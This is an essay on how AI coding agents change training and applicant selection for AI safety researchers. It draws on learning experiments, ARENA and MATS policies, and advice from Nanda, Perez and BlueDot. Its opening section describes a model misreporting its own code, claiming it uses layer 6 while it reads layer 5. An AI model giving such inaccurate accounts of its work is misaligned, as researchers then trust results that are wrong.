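### The weak point of each

Asking the same model to explain its code is a poor check, because the explanation can repeat the mistake in the code. Suppose a researcher wants to build a steering vector from the activations at layer 6 and add it back at layer 6. One widely used library puts the model's input at position 0 in its list of activations, so position 6 holds the output of what the rest of the code calls layer 5. A model that overlooks this will write code that reads the activations at layer 5 and adds the vector at layer 6. It will then describe both steps as using layer 6, and will probably answer further questions the same way.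 The steering may still partly work, so the researcher may not notice the mistake.

A researcher could catch this bug by running one sentence through the model and checking that the numbers at the two places are identical. This test doesn't depend on the AI assistant's assessment of its own code, but a beginner who has never written such code may not know enough to think of it. Models that review code also need to run it, since Bai and colleagues' evaluator was much less reliable when it could only read the code.

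Writing code by hand also leaves less time for experiments. Suppose a sprint has 25 hours for experiments, and each experiment needs an hour of thought about what to try and what the result means. If the code takes three hours to write by hand, the researcher finishes six experiments. If an agent writes it in ten minutes, the researcher finishes 21. Adding an hour of checking per experiment reduces that to 11, which is still nearly twice as many as by hand.

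People may also learn less from the 21 unchecked experiments than one would expect from that many. A person develops judgement by comparing predictions with results, and a bug can make a good prediction look wrong or a bad one look right. Someone who learns from buggy results may become more confident without becoming more accurate, which is the danger Nanda describes in novices.

Nanda's rewriting rule takes much less time than coding everything by hand. A researcher who spends three hours rewriting each of the two most important experiments still has time for eight checked experiments instead of 11. The rewrite helps because two versions written separately are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so if their results differ, at least one is wrong. The check is weaker if the researcher copies the structure of the model's version, and it can't catch a mistake in the idea behind the experiment.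 Only someone who can write the code can do the rewrite, which is the best argument for Nanda's month of tutorials before a sprint.

Agents also change the ranking of skills. Choosing the next experiment was slow to learn partly because each experiment took days to build. If an agent can run one within the hour, the researcher finds out the same afternoon whether it was informative. Under Nanda's own principle, newcomers would then practise prioritisation earlier than he proposed, as BlueDot suggests. Neither approach speeds up the slowest feedback, because it may take months to learn whether a question was worth asking.

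### Experiments on learning with AI

Several experiments have tested how much people learn when a model does part of the work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and Trio's concepts.

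The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Quiz scores differed most on the debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

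The average hides large differences among the people who had the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using it:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
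| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. The third row is close to Nanda's rule for tutorials. People who worked that way took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. BlueDot's advice to generate the code and then question the model about it resembles the first row, which has the highest score but only two people. A sprint participant who generates the code but skips the questions belongs in the fourth row.

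Nobody assigned people to these groups, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after a single short session, and the assistant worked in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users would spend less time thinking about what to ask.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a later experiment, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their files, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent produced more accurate pages in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code, even though the agent showed them every change and summarised its work. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least.

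All the students then had to add features without the agent. The agent's users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot's users did better. The comprehension test partly measured whether students remembered which functions their code contained, which someone supervising agents can look up. There was a clear gap on every type of question except those about what would happen if a piece of code changed, which may be closest to what a researcher needs to know.

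The students' background knowledge predicted how well they understood their code in both the chatbot and agent groups, but it predicted the quality of the first page only in the chatbot group. Novices with an agent handed in work as good as the experts', so the finished page no longer showed who understood the code. This matters to any programme that selects people by their code.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern in 55 first-year students who wrote short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89% against 69%) but lower on questions about the work, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot little in between, so the students with ChatGPT had learned less to begin with.

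Other studies found no clear harm. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning in programming* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of learning with 1,069 participants. When the final test banned AI, learners who had used it did about as well as the others (−0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24). The interval includes both a moderate loss and a modest gain, and individual results varied a great deal. When the test allowed AI, the AI group did much better (0.76). *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 69 novices aged 10 to 17. Those given OpenAI's Codex model did far better than the others in training and about as well on a test without it.

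The design of the assistant seems to explain some of this variation. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) summarises a trial with nearly 1,000 students, in which unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of that drop. In a preregistered trial of 54 people, *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a plain chatbot, a chatbot acting as a teacher, and the same model combined with a workbench where learners wrote, ran and debugged code themselves. The workbench group improved most, among both weaker and stronger starters. But the trial had no group without AI, so it shows only which kind of AI help worked best. The result fits another of Nanda's suggestions, to ask a model for exercises with blank functions to fill in and tests to check them.

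These experiments support Nanda's rule for tutorials more than a general ban. They are less relevant to BlueDot's main claim, because they tested whether people could program or understand code. None of them tested whether people who delegate the coding become better at choosing experiments.

### Courses and applications

ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that prepares people for technical work on AI safety, still teaches through exercises. In its eighth round, in May and June 2026, participants worked in pairs on problems in neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning and model evaluation. Their average confidence that they could build a simple transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10. When ARENA published new exercises on alignment science, it recommended its "Transformers from Scratch" material as the prerequisite for all of them.

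Agentic coding workflows were among the additions participants most often requested from ARENA. The announcement for its ninth round, in October and November 2026, still lists "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning" as a topic, a line that must be left over from an earlier year.

Participants in ARENA's sixth round thought they would have needed 3.5 weeks to learn the interpretability material on their own. That estimate fell to 3.2 weeks in the seventh round and 2.4 in the eighth. The drop may reflect better AI tutors, but participants were guessing about something they hadn't done, the eighth group was ARENA's most academically senior so far, and the material had changed.

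A research manager at MATS argued in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that ARENA's exercises teach the wrong skills. The exercises are small, with one right answer and ready-made tests, whereas researchers code with language models and have to decide what to try. The manager proposed making the existing material an entry requirement and replacing the course with an introductory week on topics such as Claude Code and renting GPUs, followed by four one-week research sprints.

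A former participant agreed in the comments. They thought agents had made the "nitty gritty details" in the exercises fairly safe to ignore, and said the practice had done little for their research. But they had already learned the details, so they can't know how they would judge an agent's work without them. An ARENA staff member replied that sprints would probably be more effective for people who already knew the material, but that few would get through it alone. The staff member added that many programmes already offer research practice and fewer teach the underlying skills. By that argument, ARENA should leave sprints to other programmes even if sprints are the better training, because beginners can do both.

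Applications raise a different problem, because the programme wants to know what the applicant can do. According to its *Frequently asked questions* for the programme starting in January 2027, MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application, unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify people. Monitoring is probably necessary, because in the first pilot for their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning.

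Nanda's own stream, by contrast, let applicants use any AI tools they liked, because he wanted to see how well they would do with the tools they would really use. In summer 2025, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. Nanda held them responsible for the quality of the result and would reject write-ups that read like "LLM slop". Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that working code would reveal little about an applicant in such a test, but the applicant still has to choose the problem and explain what the evidence shows.

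### Three years of advice

| Date | Source | What a beginner should master | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Perez | Getting ideas to work quickly, then choosing good next steps | Mostly the thing being studied |
| January 2025 | Hughes and Perez | Quick tests first, careful engineering later, and the tools for both | An essential help in writing code |
| September 2025 | Nanda | Core techniques, then writing and debugging experiments; taste later | Tutor in exercises, co-writer in projects |
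| Undated, 2025 or later | BlueDot | Research taste, writing up, and coding with AI | Writes all the code in a short sprint |
| Mid-2026 | ARENA | Building, training and evaluating models | Mainly the thing being studied |
| 2026 | *Tips on Leveraging AI for Empirical Research* | Briefing agents and reviewing their work | Runs whole experiments |

Much of this advice would make sense without AI assistants. In 2024, Perez already favoured testing ideas as fast as possible and valued the ability to choose a project's direction. Nanda's scepticism towards exciting results applies equally when a person wrote the code. Some changes in what beginners study are unrelated to the tools. For example, Nanda now steers them away from small refinements of sparse autoencoders.

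AI tools have changed who writes the code. Perez valued fast coding because it allows more attempts, and BlueDot gives the same reason for not coding at all. Newcomers now also have to learn how to check code they didn't write and how to divide a project between themselves and an agent. Rules about when not to use the assistant are also new.

Selection of applicants has changed more slowly. LASR Labs, a research programme for people entering AI safety, still referred summer 2026 applicants to Perez's 2024 tips to explain how it judges technical and research ability. It also set aside the first week for participants to practise choosing worthwhile projects. Nanda ranks this skill among the slowest to learn, and agents can't yet reliably make these choices for them.
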